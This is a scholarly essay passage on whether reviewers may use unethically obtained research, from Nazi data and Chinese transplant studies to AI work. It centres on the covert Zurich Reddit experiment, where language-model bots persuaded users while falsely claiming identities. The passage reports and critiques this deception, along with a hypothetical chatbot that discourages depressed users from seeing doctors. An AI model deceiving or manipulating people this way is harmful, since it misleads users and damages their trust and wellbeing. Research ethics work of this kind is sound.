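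### Beecher and the Declaration of Helsinki

Editors also had to decide how to handle unethical research by their own colleagues. In 1966 Henry Beecher, a doctor at Massachusetts General Hospital, published "Ethics and Clinical Research" in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* recounts that he looked at 100 consecutive articles from a single year of an excellent journal and found that twelve raised serious ethical concerns. These researchers were not working for a criminal regime, and they presumably wanted to publish again.

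Beecher thought journals should refuse to publish even valuable data if researchers had obtained them improperly. He expected this to discourage unethical experiments, because few people would run a study they could never publish. Medicine would lose some knowledge, but he thought it would suffer a greater moral loss by publishing. He admitted that this was debatable. Others preferred to publish such work with a stern editorial comment, but he thought doing so without seeming hypocritical would take exceptional skill.

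The World Medical Association takes Beecher's side in the Declaration of Helsinki, its rules for medical research on people. Under the current version, from 2024, journals should not accept reports of research that breaches the Declaration's principles, and there is no exception for results that would save lives. Researchers must also make all their results public, including disappointing ones, so a researcher who has already run an unethical study can't easily satisfy the Declaration whether she publishes or not.

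The Declaration is much less help to a reviewer, because it covers what editors should do with a manuscript but not whether anyone may cite a tainted study that is already in print or, like the Zurich abstract, in circulation.

### The American Medical Association's conditions

In 1997 the American Medical Association's House of Delegates asked for a policy forbidding the use of any material produced in breach of the Nuremberg Code, the rules for human experiments written after the trial of the Nazi doctors. The association's ethics council advised against it the following year, arguing that ethical standards have grey zones and that medicine had already absorbed a great deal of tainted knowledge. For example, the anatomist Vesalius based his 1543 book on dissections of executed criminals, and doctors often cite such work without mentioning its origins.

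The council proposed conditions instead. The current version, the AMA's *7.2.2 Release of Data from Unethical Experiments* (2022), allows doctors to use or publish the findings of an unethical experiment only if three things are true.

First, rigorous scientific analysis must have validated the data. Decades of citations by respected colleagues, which Berger accused hypothermia researchers of relying on, are not enough.

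Second, doctors may use the data only if no data from ethical research would serve the same purpose. In 1998 the council gave the example of the Pernkopf atlas, an anatomy book with pictures of Nazi victims, which it thought doctors could replace with modern photographs and computer models that teach better. At that time the council required doctors to prefer "existing" ethical data. The current text omits "existing", so one could read it as telling doctors to run a new study if they can do so ethically.

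The third and most demanding condition is that people would "certainly" die without the knowledge. Research usually changes the odds of survival and is rarely the only thing that determines whether someone lives. Hayward's estimates could help rescuers decide how long to keep searching, but he could hardly have shown that a particular boater would die without them. The phosgene data would also have failed this condition if Thomas was right about the alternatives.

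The first two conditions are also hard to meet together, for the same reason that the Dachau data were so hard to assess. Researchers usually validate a finding by repeating the study, but if they can do that ethically, the new study is a substitute for the original data. Data can meet both conditions only if researchers can check them without replacing them, for example by examining the original records or by comparing part of the data with evidence from accidents. Few data sets will qualify, and even then the AMA says only that using them "may be permissible".

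The council's original proposal was less strict about most research. It reserved the test of certain death for cruel and inhumane experiments such as those of the Nazis. For other unethical studies, it required only that the data be accurate, that no other data exist, and that doctors need the data to advance knowledge and save lives. The current text has only the stricter test. The council probably didn't intend it for lesser breaches, since its 1998 report says that experiments in the grey zones need careful review and doesn't recommend banning them.

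At least one critic thinks the AMA is too lenient. *When Research Serves Good Purposes*, by Kenneth Kirkwood, adds questions about who collected the data and who would gain from their use. Jewish doctors in the Warsaw Ghetto, for instance, kept detailed records of starvation among their fellow prisoners. Because they had not caused the suffering they recorded, Kirkwood would allow their work to be used more freely than the oppressors' research. He also suggests that using tainted data may be easier to justify if it benefits the victims' relatives or community. This idea is attractive, but it could lead researchers to assume that the victims' families want the data used without asking them.

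Anyone who does publish or cite such data then has four duties under the AMA's rule:

- She must disclose that the research did not meet today's ethical standards.
- She must describe clearly what was unethical about it. The phosgene draft, with its "prisoners of war", would have failed here.
- She must give a compelling ethical reason for using the data, such as saving lives when there is no other evidence.
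- She must pay respect to the victims.

In 1998 the council also asked authors not to trivialise what the victims had suffered. This last duty is the vaguest, because it rules out some ways of writing without specifying what respect would look like. Caplan suggests paying attention to words, since calling the Dachau killings a "trial" run by "scientists" lends them some of the authority of medicine. He nonetheless thinks that the hypothermia doctors were expert scientists trying to produce valid data. A disclaimer tells readers what they are relying on, but the council warned that it doesn't put right what the researchers did.

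### Chinese transplant research

Hospitals in China have taken organs for transplant from executed prisoners who did not consent. When editors consider research on organ transplants there, they can't assume that the practice is over, the way they could with the Nazi experiments.

In 2019 the bioethicist Wendy Rogers and her colleagues published a scoping review (a survey of the existing research on a topic) of 445 studies of Chinese transplants, covering 85,477 transplants in all. *Clamping down on unethical research*, by Rogers, Ballantyne and colleagues, gives the main results. In 92.5% of the papers, the authors did not say whether any organs came from executed prisoners, and in 99% they did not say whether the people whose organs they used had consented.

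An omission does not prove that a particular surgeon used a prisoner's organs, since some authors may have reported their work badly. But accepted international standards ban publishing research that uses material from executed prisoners, so the journals should have asked where the organs came from. Rogers and colleagues also cite the China Tribunal, an inquiry chaired by the British barrister Geoffrey Nice, which found evidence that forced organ harvesting from prisoners of conscience was substantial and still going on. They conclude that no one can verify that any Chinese transplant study used only organs from volunteers.

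Two journals, *Transplantation* and *PLoS One*, investigated papers from the review and retracted some. In 2020 Rogers and colleagues called on other journals to do the same with the remaining papers. They also wanted a moratorium on new transplant research from China and an international summit to agree on a policy. Rogers was a director of an organisation that campaigns against transplant abuse in China, and Ballantyne sat on one of its committees. Readers therefore have reason to examine the proposed moratorium carefully, but these affiliations matter less for the counts, which anyone can check against the published papers.

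Their position is stricter than the AMA's in one respect. They accept that it may sometimes be right to publish unethical research from the past, but they oppose publishing research while the abuse behind it continues, because they think this makes editors and readers complicit in the abuse. A retraction can therefore help discourage ongoing abuse, which excluding the phosgene data could not do because those experiments had already ended. If surgeons need publications for their careers, journals that refuse their papers give them a reason to change where they get the organs they transplant.

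### How AI evidence differs

AI researchers have not done anything comparable to these experiments. The wrongs behind their evidence are mostly milder, such as deceiving people on a forum or reading messages people thought were private. The council's earlier advice to review grey-zone studies carefully fits these cases better than the test of certain death.

The wrongs are also more recent, so the people affected are usually alive to give their opinion. Caplan noticed that people invoked the views of camp survivors less often as the survivors died. A reviewer of the Reddit experiment can still write to the forum's moderators.

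Researchers are also more likely to repeat these wrongs, because anyone with a language model and a few dozen accounts could deceive another forum, while almost nobody could set up another Dachau. Beecher's argument for refusing publication is therefore stronger for AI than for the Nazi data, at least when the researchers are academics who want to publish. It is weaker against a company that runs a covert test to improve its own product, since the company benefits even if no journal publishes the results.

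## Does using such results wrong anyone?

A reviewer who cites the Reddit experiment deceives nobody and cannot change what happened on the forum. If citing it is wrong, it must be wrong for a different reason than the experiment was. Critics of using tainted results think that the reviewer insults the people who were deceived, shares the researchers' guilt, or encourages others to run similar experiments. Defenders reply that refusing to use the results can also harm people, if the results would have protected them.

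### Disrespect

The argument from respect is usually Kantian:

1. The researchers used people as a means to knowledge without asking them.
2. Anyone who uses the results treats the same people as a means to knowledge again, still without asking.
3. Treating people this way is wrong, however much good comes of it.
4. So using the results is wrong.

In *Indignity of Nazi data*, Farahani and Janhonen (2024) describe the worry that using such results treats victims as a resource to keep exploiting, though they would allow some uses.

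The second premise is the doubtful one. Kant objected to treating people *merely* as means, and whether a reader does that depends on why she wants the results. A reviewer who cites the Reddit experiment to warn forum users about covert persuasion is acting partly for the sake of the people the researchers deceived, unlike a marketing firm that studies the successful replies to build better bots. The premise also fits reanalysis better than citation, because an analyst goes back to what particular people wrote.

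Kant's view also makes it hard to see how a citation could take away anyone's dignity. He thought dignity was unconditional, so even the Nazi doctors could not take it away. Yet some survivors say that using the data harms them. Farahani and Janhonen discuss an answer by Quinn, who has written a book on the Nazi data. She ties dignity to control over one's own life, which people can have more or less of. The victims lost nearly all of that control, and they or their families can regain some by deciding what happens to the data. On this account, a reviewer needs their permission, and the objection no longer applies if they give it.

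It is difficult to get permission from a large group, such as the hundreds of people whose posts the Zurich researchers analysed. If every poster has a veto, one person who never answers messages can block any use. If the moderators decide, they speak for posters who may disagree with them. Farahani and Janhonen would give the decision to a UNESCO board of bioethicists, doctors, scientists and victims' representatives. They would also require a minimum health benefit, measured in quality-adjusted life years. Nobody has set up such a board, and the health measure would suit few AI studies, but a reviewer could still give victims a say without giving each of them a veto.

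Some people argue instead that using the data honours the victims, because their suffering then contributes to something good. Giubilini, Minerva and colleagues (2021), in *The ‘Ethical’ COVID-19 Vaccine is the One that Preserves Lives*, report that some Holocaust survivors accepted this if the benefit to humanity was clear and significant, while others did not. Farahani and Janhonen criticise the claim because it values the victims for their usefulness, much as the experimenters did. Their criticism seems right when a stranger makes the claim, but is much weaker when a survivor hopes that some good will come of what she went through.

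### Complicity

The charge of complicity needs an account of what complicity is. *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, a paper on fertility medicine, summarises a well-known one by Lepora and Goodin. They think a person is complicit in someone else's wrong if she contributes to it voluntarily and knows, or ought to know, both that she is contributing and that it is wrong. She need not share the wrongdoer's aims. The argument then runs:

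1. Someone who knowingly contributes to another person's wrong is complicit in it.
2. Using the results of a wrongful study contributes to the wrong.
3. A reviewer who has read how the researchers got their data knows this.
4. So she is complicit if she uses the results.

If the study is over, the second premise looks false. The Zurich researchers stopped posting in March 2025, so no citation written since then can have helped them carry out the experiment. By contrast, *Making sense of it all* applies Lepora and Goodin's account to people who knew that the Chinese scientist He Jiankui was planning to create gene-edited babies and kept quiet. It treats their silence as a possible contribution because they knew the basic facts before the harm was complete. A reviewer would be in a similar position if a colleague told her about a covert experiment that was still running.

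A critic could still say that a reviewer condones the wrong. *An ethical defense of safer supply*, a paper on services for people who use drugs, describes Gregory Mellema's distinction between three forms of complicity. A person can enable a harm by supplying a key ingredient, facilitate it by making it more likely, or condone it by endorsing it openly or by implication. Of these, only condoning is easy to do after the event.

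Farahani and Janhonen think that using Nazi data implicitly endorses the research as a whole, including its methods, even if the user doesn't intend this. They call this complicity by flattery, a category from Thomas Aquinas, and add a second kind for users who fail to denounce what was done. But Berger printed the Dachau data to call them worthless, and he clearly wasn't endorsing the experiments. A reviewer can avoid the second kind of complicity by describing the wrong plainly. To avoid flattery, Farahani and Janhonen suggest marking references to unethical research and leaving out the researchers' names. The mark seems useful, but leaving out the names would make the study harder to find and check.

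A better version of the second premise starts from the fact that academics often run a study because they expect others to cite it. Reviewers created that expectation as a group, though not individually, by citing interesting results without asking how researchers obtained them. The habit of citing may therefore contribute to a wrong committed before anyone cites the study. If so, the complaint about complicity is a complaint about incentives, and its force depends on whether refusing to cite such studies would change what researchers do.

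### Wrongs that are still going on

The case for refusal is stronger if the wrong continues. Writing about Chinese transplant research, Higgins and colleagues give four reasons why justifications that might hold for past research fail while the unethical practice continues. They argue that using the research shows a lack of respect and concern for the victims, undermines efforts to stop the practice, creates "moral taint", and makes the user complicit in continuing harm.

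Two of these reasons clearly depend on timing, because nobody can deter or contribute to a crime that has ended. What journals do today could still influence surgeons who may take another prisoner's organs next month. Respect also seems more urgent when more people are in danger. But if data are morally tainted by how researchers got them, the taint should be just as bad eighty years later. So either taint also counts against using historical data, which Higgins and colleagues would sometimes allow, or it adds little to the other three reasons.

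"Non-use" can take three forms: researchers and reviewers can decline to use a paper that is already in print, editors can decline to publish a new one, and publishers can retract an old one. Higgins and colleagues want all three for Chinese transplant research. Someone could accept only some of them, for instance by asking a journal to reject new papers while allowing reviewers to discuss old ones. A reviewer controls only the first, which probably has the least effect on a surgeon's career.

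It is often unclear whether a wrong in AI research is "ongoing", because the answer depends on how broadly the wrong is defined. The Reddit experiment is over, but other people are probably still experimenting on internet users in secret. The transplant case is easier because the same kind of institution was doing the same thing and publishing the results. For AI research, a reasonable test is to count a wrong as ongoing if the people or organisations behind a study are still wronging anyone in the same way and would gain if a reviewer used their work. A company that continues to test its chatbot on users without telling them would meet this test.

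The paper drew several replies. In *Is it unethical to publish data from Chinese transplant research?*, Goldstein and Peterson (2020) agree that taking organs from prisoners without consent is a crime against humanity, but they question whether journals should therefore refuse the data. If journals withhold valid and valuable results, other researchers may repeat the studies, exposing new participants to risks to produce knowledge that already exists.

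Rogers and colleagues, the same four authors in a different order, admit that this has intuitive appeal. Refusing the data does seem to breach a basic principle of research ethics, that researchers should expose people to risk only to learn something new and valuable. They answer that the argument depends heavily on the data being valid and valuable. One liver transplant paper illustrates why that is unsafe to assume. According to the notice headed *RETRACTION*, its patients had transplants between 2002 and 2007, before China had a voluntary organ donation programme, and the authors did not answer questions about where the livers came from. The paper also used duplicate graphs for what were supposed to be different experiments. One paper can't establish how common this is, but researchers who hide where organs came from give readers a reason to doubt the rest of what they report.

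Goldstein and Peterson's argument is weaker for the Reddit experiment in one way, because a persuasion study with consent exposes its volunteers to little risk, so repeating it properly would hardly burden them. The argument is stronger in another way, because the Zurich researchers justified their secrecy partly by claiming that nobody had run a large experiment in a natural setting. If reviewers ignore their experiment, the next team can make the same claim. The forum's moderators feared that publication would encourage imitators, but ignoring the experiment might also encourage them.

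Rogers and colleagues also responded to Bramstedt, who supported their position and went further. She suggested that data unfit to publish may also be unfit to use, and that their holders should destroy them. She pointed out that some victims of the Nazi experiments survived and could give their views, while executed prisoners cannot. She added that publishing honours the author instead of the dead. The last point is a good one, but destroying the data seems a mistake because investigators may need them to prove what happened and victims may want the evidence kept. Farahani and Janhonen cite Velvl Greene, who opposed destroying Nazi data because it could lead people to suppress other records.

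### The case for use

The usual arguments for using tainted results are short, and each has a serious reply.

| Premises | Conclusion | Best reply |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers have already done the harm. Refusing their results undoes none of it. | Refusal does the victims no good. | It may spare other people later, and seeing the results in print can distress the victims again. |
| The results could protect people. Letting someone come to harm is as bad as harming her. | A reviewer who discards the results does wrong. | Many people reject the second premise, and the first is true only of sound results that tell readers something new. |
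| A citation tells readers where a claim comes from. An author can give that information and condemn the source. | Citing is not endorsing. | A hostile citation still adds to the researchers' citation count. |
| The victims' wishes should carry great weight. Some victims want good to come of what happened. | Use can be what the victims want. | Somebody has to ask them, and they may disagree with one another. |

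The first argument, that refusing the results can't undo the harm, is probably the most common and the least useful. It's true of every past wrong, so if it were enough, nobody would have a reason to refuse stolen goods once the thief had got away. But it does correct the mistaken belief that a reviewer helps the people in the study by refusing the results.

In *Forbidding Nasty Knowledge* (1997), the philosopher Godlovitch takes the second argument seriously but doesn't think it settles everything. He finds it questionable to forbid knowledge that could help us, however wrongly someone obtained it, and thinks any humane, practical person would use it. But he thinks the moral unease that remains is more than squeamishness. He examines several arguments meant to remove it and finds that none works.

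Godlovitch also notices that people are inconsistent. They benefit all the time from evils of the distant past without unease, while the Nazi experiments still trouble them. He explains this by a principle of "decent delay", which lets people ignore where a benefit came from once enough time has passed. The principle rests on fading memory. Forgetting old evils lets people get on with their lives and keeps them sensitive to evils closer to them. He cautions that this may only explain the inconsistency and not justify it.

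A decent delay before using tainted results helps little with AI evidence. Doctors can still use a finding about the human body decades later, but an experiment on the language models of early 2025 is already losing its relevance to newer ones. Few people would want the results after a decent delay, so a reviewer has to decide while the victims still remember what happened. Caplan also wants teachers and authors to be explicit about the history behind such information, so on his view it would be a failure to let its origin fade, even after a long time.

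Giubilini and colleagues make the boldest claim for use. They discuss COVID-19 vaccines that scientists developed with a line of cells taken from a foetus aborted in 1972, possibly without the woman's consent. Their argument is roughly this:

1. A causal link to a past wrong does not by itself make present research unethical.
2. In a pandemic, delay costs lives.
3. Avoiding the cell line would cause delay.
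4. So using it is acceptable, and even "ethically required".

They apply the same reasoning to the Nazi data if the benefit is large enough and authors acknowledge what was done to the victims. This is compatible with Higgins and colleagues' view of historical research, because growing more of the old cells doesn't require repeating the original wrong.

The argument is strong for vaccines because there are few steps between the tainted material and the lives saved. Scientists use the cells to make a vaccine, and the vaccine prevents deaths. A finding in a safety review helps only if somebody reads it, believes it and changes a policy or a product, and the change works. Any of these steps can fail, so a reviewer can rarely claim that she is required to use a tainted result for the reason Giubilini and colleagues give, though a review that a government relies on for an urgent decision might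 come close.

### What refusal would prevent

The argument from deterrence is easiest to assess as an inequality. Suppose that *n* is the number of similar unethical studies that researchers would run if reviewers used such results freely, *p* is the share of those studies that refusal would prevent, *h* is the average harm each would do, and *K* is the value of the knowledge that readers would lose. On deterrence grounds alone, refusing is worthwhile only if

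*n* × *p* × *h* > *K*

How many people a refusal protects depends heavily on whether others refuse too. Suppose that ten teams would each run a covert persuasion experiment on 500 people over the next five years. If every journal and reviewer refused such work, half the teams might give up, which would spare 2,500 people. If only one review refused, it might have a one in a hundred chance of stopping one team, which would spare five people on average. These numbers are invented, and even with real ones, the comparison with *K* would be hard, because it means weighing the wrong of deceiving someone against the value of protecting someone else.

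Two things complicate *K*. When a single review leaves a study out, less than the study's full value is lost, since readers may find it elsewhere. But a general refusal means losing the value of every such study that researchers run anyway. In the example, five of the ten teams would still deceive 2,500 people, and nobody would use what they learned. If Goldstein and Peterson are right that researchers repeat work they can't use, *p* could even be negative.

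Farahani and Janhonen report an argument for judging refusal to use tainted results as a general rule. If scientists see that others will use the results of wrongdoing, they may conclude that they can do wrong and benefit from it, and the public may stop trusting science. Judging the rule seems right, since a single review has so little influence. But a rule can allow exceptions. If reviewers use a tainted finding only when it is unusually important and always describe the wrong, few researchers could count on the exception.

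Refusing to cite tainted studies is most likely to influence academics, who need publications, but they won't notice if a review leaves a study out without saying so. The reviewer may have disliked its methods, never found it, or thought it irrelevant. To deter anyone, reviewers would have to announce their rule beforehand and list the studies they excluded under it. The Reddit case also suggests that exposure can be more effective than silence. The researchers dropped their plans to publish only after the moderators had told the forum about the experiment and Reddit had threatened legal action. A review that describes the deception in detail may discourage imitators more than one that never mentions it.

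A company that runs a covert test to improve its own product has little reason to care whether a reviewer cites it. But when a company runs a study to convince an outsider, the outsider's refusal to use it can matter a great deal. The National Research Council's *Intentional Human Dosing Studies for EPA Regulatory Purposes* (2004) describes an example from the pesticide industry.

The EPA, which excluded the phosgene data, normally sets a safe dose for people by dividing the highest dose that did not harm animals by a safety factor. Part of that factor, usually ten, allows for the possibility that people are more sensitive than animals. After a 1996 law tightened the standards, several manufacturers gave pesticides to human volunteers, hoping to show that the factor of ten was unnecessary. In 1998 the EPA announced that it would not use the studies until it had settled the ethical and scientific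 questions. People disagreed about whether the studies were unethical, and the National Research Council does not establish that the announcement prevented any later studies. Still, the companies had run the studies to change the EPA's decisions, so its refusal to use them took away their main benefit.

An AI company that wants a regulator or an official review to accept its product as safe has a similar incentive. If it got its reassuring evidence by testing users without consent, a refusal to rely on that evidence would weaken its case.

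### The comparison with courts

Bramstedt supported her case by comparing journals with courts, which often exclude illegally obtained evidence. The comparison is appealing because American courts also consider deterrence. If police search a home illegally, a judge will usually exclude what they found, so that police have less reason to do it again. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), the Supreme Court limited exclusion to police conduct that is deliberate enough to be deterred and blameworthy enough for deterrence to outweigh the harm of excluding evidence. This test is close to the inequality above, and it suggests that excluding a study makes more sense for a planned deception than for a careless accident.

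But a reviewer usually had no part in the study, whereas police and prosecutors both work for the state, which would gain from its own lawbreaking if courts admitted the evidence. American law is much more lenient when the state had no part in the wrong. In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), the Supreme Court allowed the government to use papers that private individuals had stolen, because no official had taken part in the theft. On this comparison, the researchers should be unable to benefit from their data, but an independent reviewer could use it.

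Excluding evidence from a trial also helps the person the police wronged, who is usually the defendant. Leaving a study out of a review does nothing comparable for the people deceived on Reddit. And a judge must either let the jury hear evidence or exclude it, whereas a reviewer can describe a study, explain what is wrong with it and give its numbers no weight.

The independent source exception to the courtroom rule allows evidence that police also obtained lawfully. In *Murray v. United States* (1988), federal agents broke into a warehouse, saw bales of marijuana, and later came back with a warrant. The Supreme Court held that the evidence could be used if the warrant was truly independent, which depended on whether the agents would have sought it without the break-in. A reviewer can likewise cite an ethical study that reached the same finding as a tainted one. She can check whether she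 would have found the ethical study anyway by asking if the search method she fixed in advance would have turned it up. The study would be less independent if the tainted results had guided the choice of what to test.

The inevitable discovery exception allows evidence that police would have found lawfully anyway. In *Nix v. Williams* (1984), a detective persuaded a murder suspect, whose lawyer was absent, to lead police to a child's body. About 200 volunteers were already searching the area, and the Supreme Court allowed evidence about the body because they would have found it.

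This exception works in the opposite direction in research ethics. A court is more willing to admit illegally obtained evidence if there was a lawful way to get it, because the court wants to put the police back where they would have been without breaking the law. The American Medical Association is less willing to allow tainted data if there is an ethical substitute, because doctors would then be relying on a wrong unnecessarily. Both positions make sense, but the second concern is usually the relevant one for a reviewer. The comparison also fails because the result of an ethical experiment isn't inevitable. The searchers were looking for a body that was certainly somewhere, whereas nobody knows what an ethical experiment will find until someone runs it. If the ethical study doesn't exist yet, the reviewer can't use its imagined result to excuse the tainted one or to replace it.

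Courts also hesitate to exclude evidence of a danger that still exists. In *INS v. Lopez-Mendoza* (1984), the Supreme Court remarked that presumably nobody would use the exclusionary rule to stop an agency from ordering repairs to a leaking hazardous waste dump. Excluding the evidence would punish past misconduct but leave the neighbours drinking contaminated water.

### Understating the risk

A safety review is more like the agency with the leaking dump than like a criminal trial. Its readers use it to decide how much protection people need, which suggests an argument that has no close counterpart for most scientific reviews:

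1. People rely on a safety review to learn about dangers.
2. Leaving out a sound and alarming result makes a danger look smaller than the evidence suggests.
3. The people exposed to the danger did nothing wrong and never agreed to be kept in the dark.
4. So the reviewer has a duty to warn them, even if researchers got the result unethically.

Suppose a covert experiment, the only study of its question, finds that a chatbot often talks depressed users out of seeing a doctor. A reviewer who omits the finding protects no one in the experiment and leaves other depressed users at risk. The victims may have more reason than anyone to want the warning published.

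American pesticide law contains a rule built on this idea. By default, the EPA may not rely on human research that falls short of its ethical standards. FindLaw's *Criteria and procedure for decisions to protect public health* sets out an exception for when the agency finds that the data are crucial to a *stricter* restriction, one that would protect public health better than any it could justify without them. For example, the EPA says it could use otherwise unacceptable research to set a tighter limit on a substance that puts children at risk. The agency must also consult its Human Studies Review Board, let the public comment, and publish a full explanation that discusses what was unethical about the research. The data must be sound too, so eCFR's *Prohibitions applying to all research subject to this subpart* (2013) requires the agency to consider whether the research met the scientific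 standards of its time, whether its subjects resembled the people at risk, and whether it had enough statistical power.

Under the rule, a manufacturer can't use an unethical study to loosen a limit, but the public can benefit from one that supports tightening it. This removes companies' motive to run such studies while preserving evidence of danger. It also makes the charge of complicity much weaker, because the people who benefit are those at risk, not those who ran the study.

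The same asymmetry would bias a review of the evidence. A reviewer who includes every tainted study that found a danger and drops every one that found none will overestimate the risk. A regulator setting a limit can defend that as caution, but a reviewer reporting an average can't, because her readers will take it as her best estimate. She could apply one standard to both kinds of finding when she estimates the risk, and keep the asymmetry for her recommendations. For example, she might describe both an alarming and a reassuring covert study, leave both out of her average, and treat only the alarming one as grounds for extra precautions until someone has repeated it properly.

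Another danger is that researchers will learn to present their work as a warning. The Zurich researchers already defended their experiment by pointing to the threat of AI propaganda. If alarming results were always exempt from the rules, academics who study AI risk could expect their results to be used no matter how they obtained them. The EPA's requirement that the data be crucial to the decision limits this problem, since most alarming studies only add to evidence that others have already collected ethically.

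The duty to warn may also require less than full use of a study. In the chatbot example, the reviewer could report that a covert experiment found signs of serious harm, say how the researchers had treated their subjects, and urge others to investigate with participants' consent. That would alert readers without asking them to trust an exact percentage. But a warning without numbers is easy to ignore, and an official choosing between a product label and a ban needs to know whether the chatbot discouraged one user in a thousand or one in three.

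## How much does a review lose by leaving a tainted study out?

The deterrence inequality compared the harm a refusal would prevent with *K*, the value of the knowledge readers would lose. *K* depends mainly on whether the finding is reliable, meaning that the study's methods give good reason to believe it, and whether it is replaceable, meaning that ethical research answers the same question at least as well. *K* is large only if the finding is reliable and cannot be replaced.

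### How wronging people can weaken a study

Scientists trust a study partly because other people can check it, and researchers who wrong their subjects often make that harder. They may have to keep their data private because the subjects never agreed to share it. A journal that follows the Declaration of Helsinki will refuse the paper, so no referee examines the analysis. Ethics committees should also stop anyone from directly replicating the study.

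The Reddit experiment has all these problems. Its researchers are also anonymous, so readers can't write to them with questions. Outsiders can't recalculate the three success rates, because the public archive doesn't show which kind of bot wrote each comment.

A finding may be true even when checks are missing, but a reviewer then has to look for the faults herself. Few scientists did this with the Dachau data, if Berger was right that they mostly copied one another's citations.

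### Weaknesses in the Reddit experiment

The Zurich researchers registered their plan in advance, randomly assigned posts to the three kinds of bot, and reported how uncertain their estimates were. But they didn't randomly assign posts to a bot or a human. *Can AI Change Your View* reports a human success rate of about 3%, which comes from ordinary comments by people who had chosen which posts to answer and how much effort to make. The researchers credited each of these comments with any delta that came later in the discussion it started, which favors the humans. They also report that the bots' quick replies don't explain the gap. But the bots skipped posts about recent events, and the researchers don't say whether they left such posts out of the human figure.

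The experiment also had no comparison group of posts that the bots left alone. A poster who was ready to change her mind might have given her delta to a human who made the same argument an hour later. The success rates measure how often posters credited the bots with changing their minds, but not how many of those posters would have kept their opinions without the bots.

The researchers discarded 583 of the 1,061 posts because someone had later deleted them. This would inflate the success rate if, for example, posters who found the replies annoying were more likely to delete their posts than posters who found them convincing. If the three conditions were about the same size, the bots earned about 70 deltas on the 478 remaining posts. Even if they earned none on the deleted posts, their success rate would be about 6.6% (70 out of 1,061), which is more than twice the human rate, rather than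 six times. The deletions therefore probably don't explain the whole gap, but they could explain much of it.

It's also unclear what made the bots successful. They posted the best of 16 drafts, whereas most people probably post their first. A propagandist could do the same, so the experiment is a fair test of what such a system can achieve, but not of how persuasive an ordinary chatbot reply is. The bots also claimed an identity in 43% of their comments, and a human who falsely claimed to be a trauma counsellor might earn more deltas too. The researchers didn't vary the lying at random, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the bots' success came from arguing well and how much from lying.

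Some of the posters whose minds the bots seemed to change may have been bots themselves. Jaidka and Ahmed mention that automated accounts may end up talking to one another, and nobody can tell how often this happens on an anonymous forum. AI may also have written some of the comments that the researchers counted as human, which makes the comparison with humans less clear.

Even a real person's delta doesn't prove a lasting change of belief. In a discussion the researchers use to illustrate the forum, one poster awards a delta for help in considering factors she had ignored, which may be far from giving up her view. Posters ask others to challenge them, so a delta may be partly a courtesy. The researchers didn't ask weeks later what anyone believed. Yet they wrote that the bots' ranking among users was approaching levels experts associate with existential risks from AI, a claim a count of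 deltas can't support.

### What studies with consent have found

Other researchers have since studied most of the same questions with people who agreed to take part. In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group that had no such conversation, people who talked to the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved about 12 points towards its side. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

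This study provides much better evidence on personalisation than the Reddit experiment. Giving the models information about the person added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated at 8.5 points without it. The Reddit experiment, with 478 posts, was far too small to detect such a slight improvement. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a method similar to the Zurich team's tournament, in which a second model picked the most promising of at least 12 replies at each turn. It added 2.3 points for open models but only about 0.6 for commercial ones. Choosing among 16 drafts may have helped the Reddit bots just as little, although the Zurich team used a different kind of judge.

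*Levers* had no human persuaders, but *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI with people who earned money for persuading others. Of its 1,242 participants, 354 were persuaders and 888 took a ten-question quiz that paid them for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone, and the rest chatted with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. Quiz takers knew their partner could be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

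Participants gave the answer they were urged to give 67.5% of the time when Claude was the persuader and 59.9% when a human was. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, the figures were 45.7% and 35.4%. But Claude's lead was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each later question, perhaps because people learned to distrust it. The Reddit bots typically left one comment on a post, so their readers may have been at their most persuadable. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 was significantly better than humans only at misleading people. The researchers compared it with the human persuaders from the first experiment, not with a new randomly assigned group.

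*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the comparison that the Reddit experiment lacked. In four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations. The researchers randomly assigned people to an AI or a human persuader and didn't tell them which, though everyone had given informed consent. The first three experiments measured opinions on British policy, again on a scale from 0 to 100.

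| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift the humans achieved, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | Practice during the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |
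| 19 professional canvassers | The list of issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, a conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. The researchers also recontacted participants from the first three experiments after five to ten months. By then, the AI's average effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, a decline that a count of deltas cannot measure.

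When the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the coached debaters, its lead over them disappeared. People on a forum can spend hours on a reply, so an advantage that comes from writing quickly should shrink there. If the bots really were several times as persuasive as humans on Reddit, a reader would not have predicted it from these experiments. A simpler explanation for the Reddit finding is that many forum users put little effort into a comment, while the typical bot comment ran to 226 words.

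Studies disagree about whether AI is more persuasive than humans. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that a chatbot changed opinions on immigration about as much as a three-minute video of a teacher did, both immediately and five weeks later. A reviewer who had only the Reddit result would miss this disagreement.

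The Reddit bots ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, and between them these teams tested all three models on people who knew they were in a study. They can also repeat their work as models improve, whereas repeating the Reddit experiment would mean deceiving another forum. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares four newer systems, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, with campaign-style videos.

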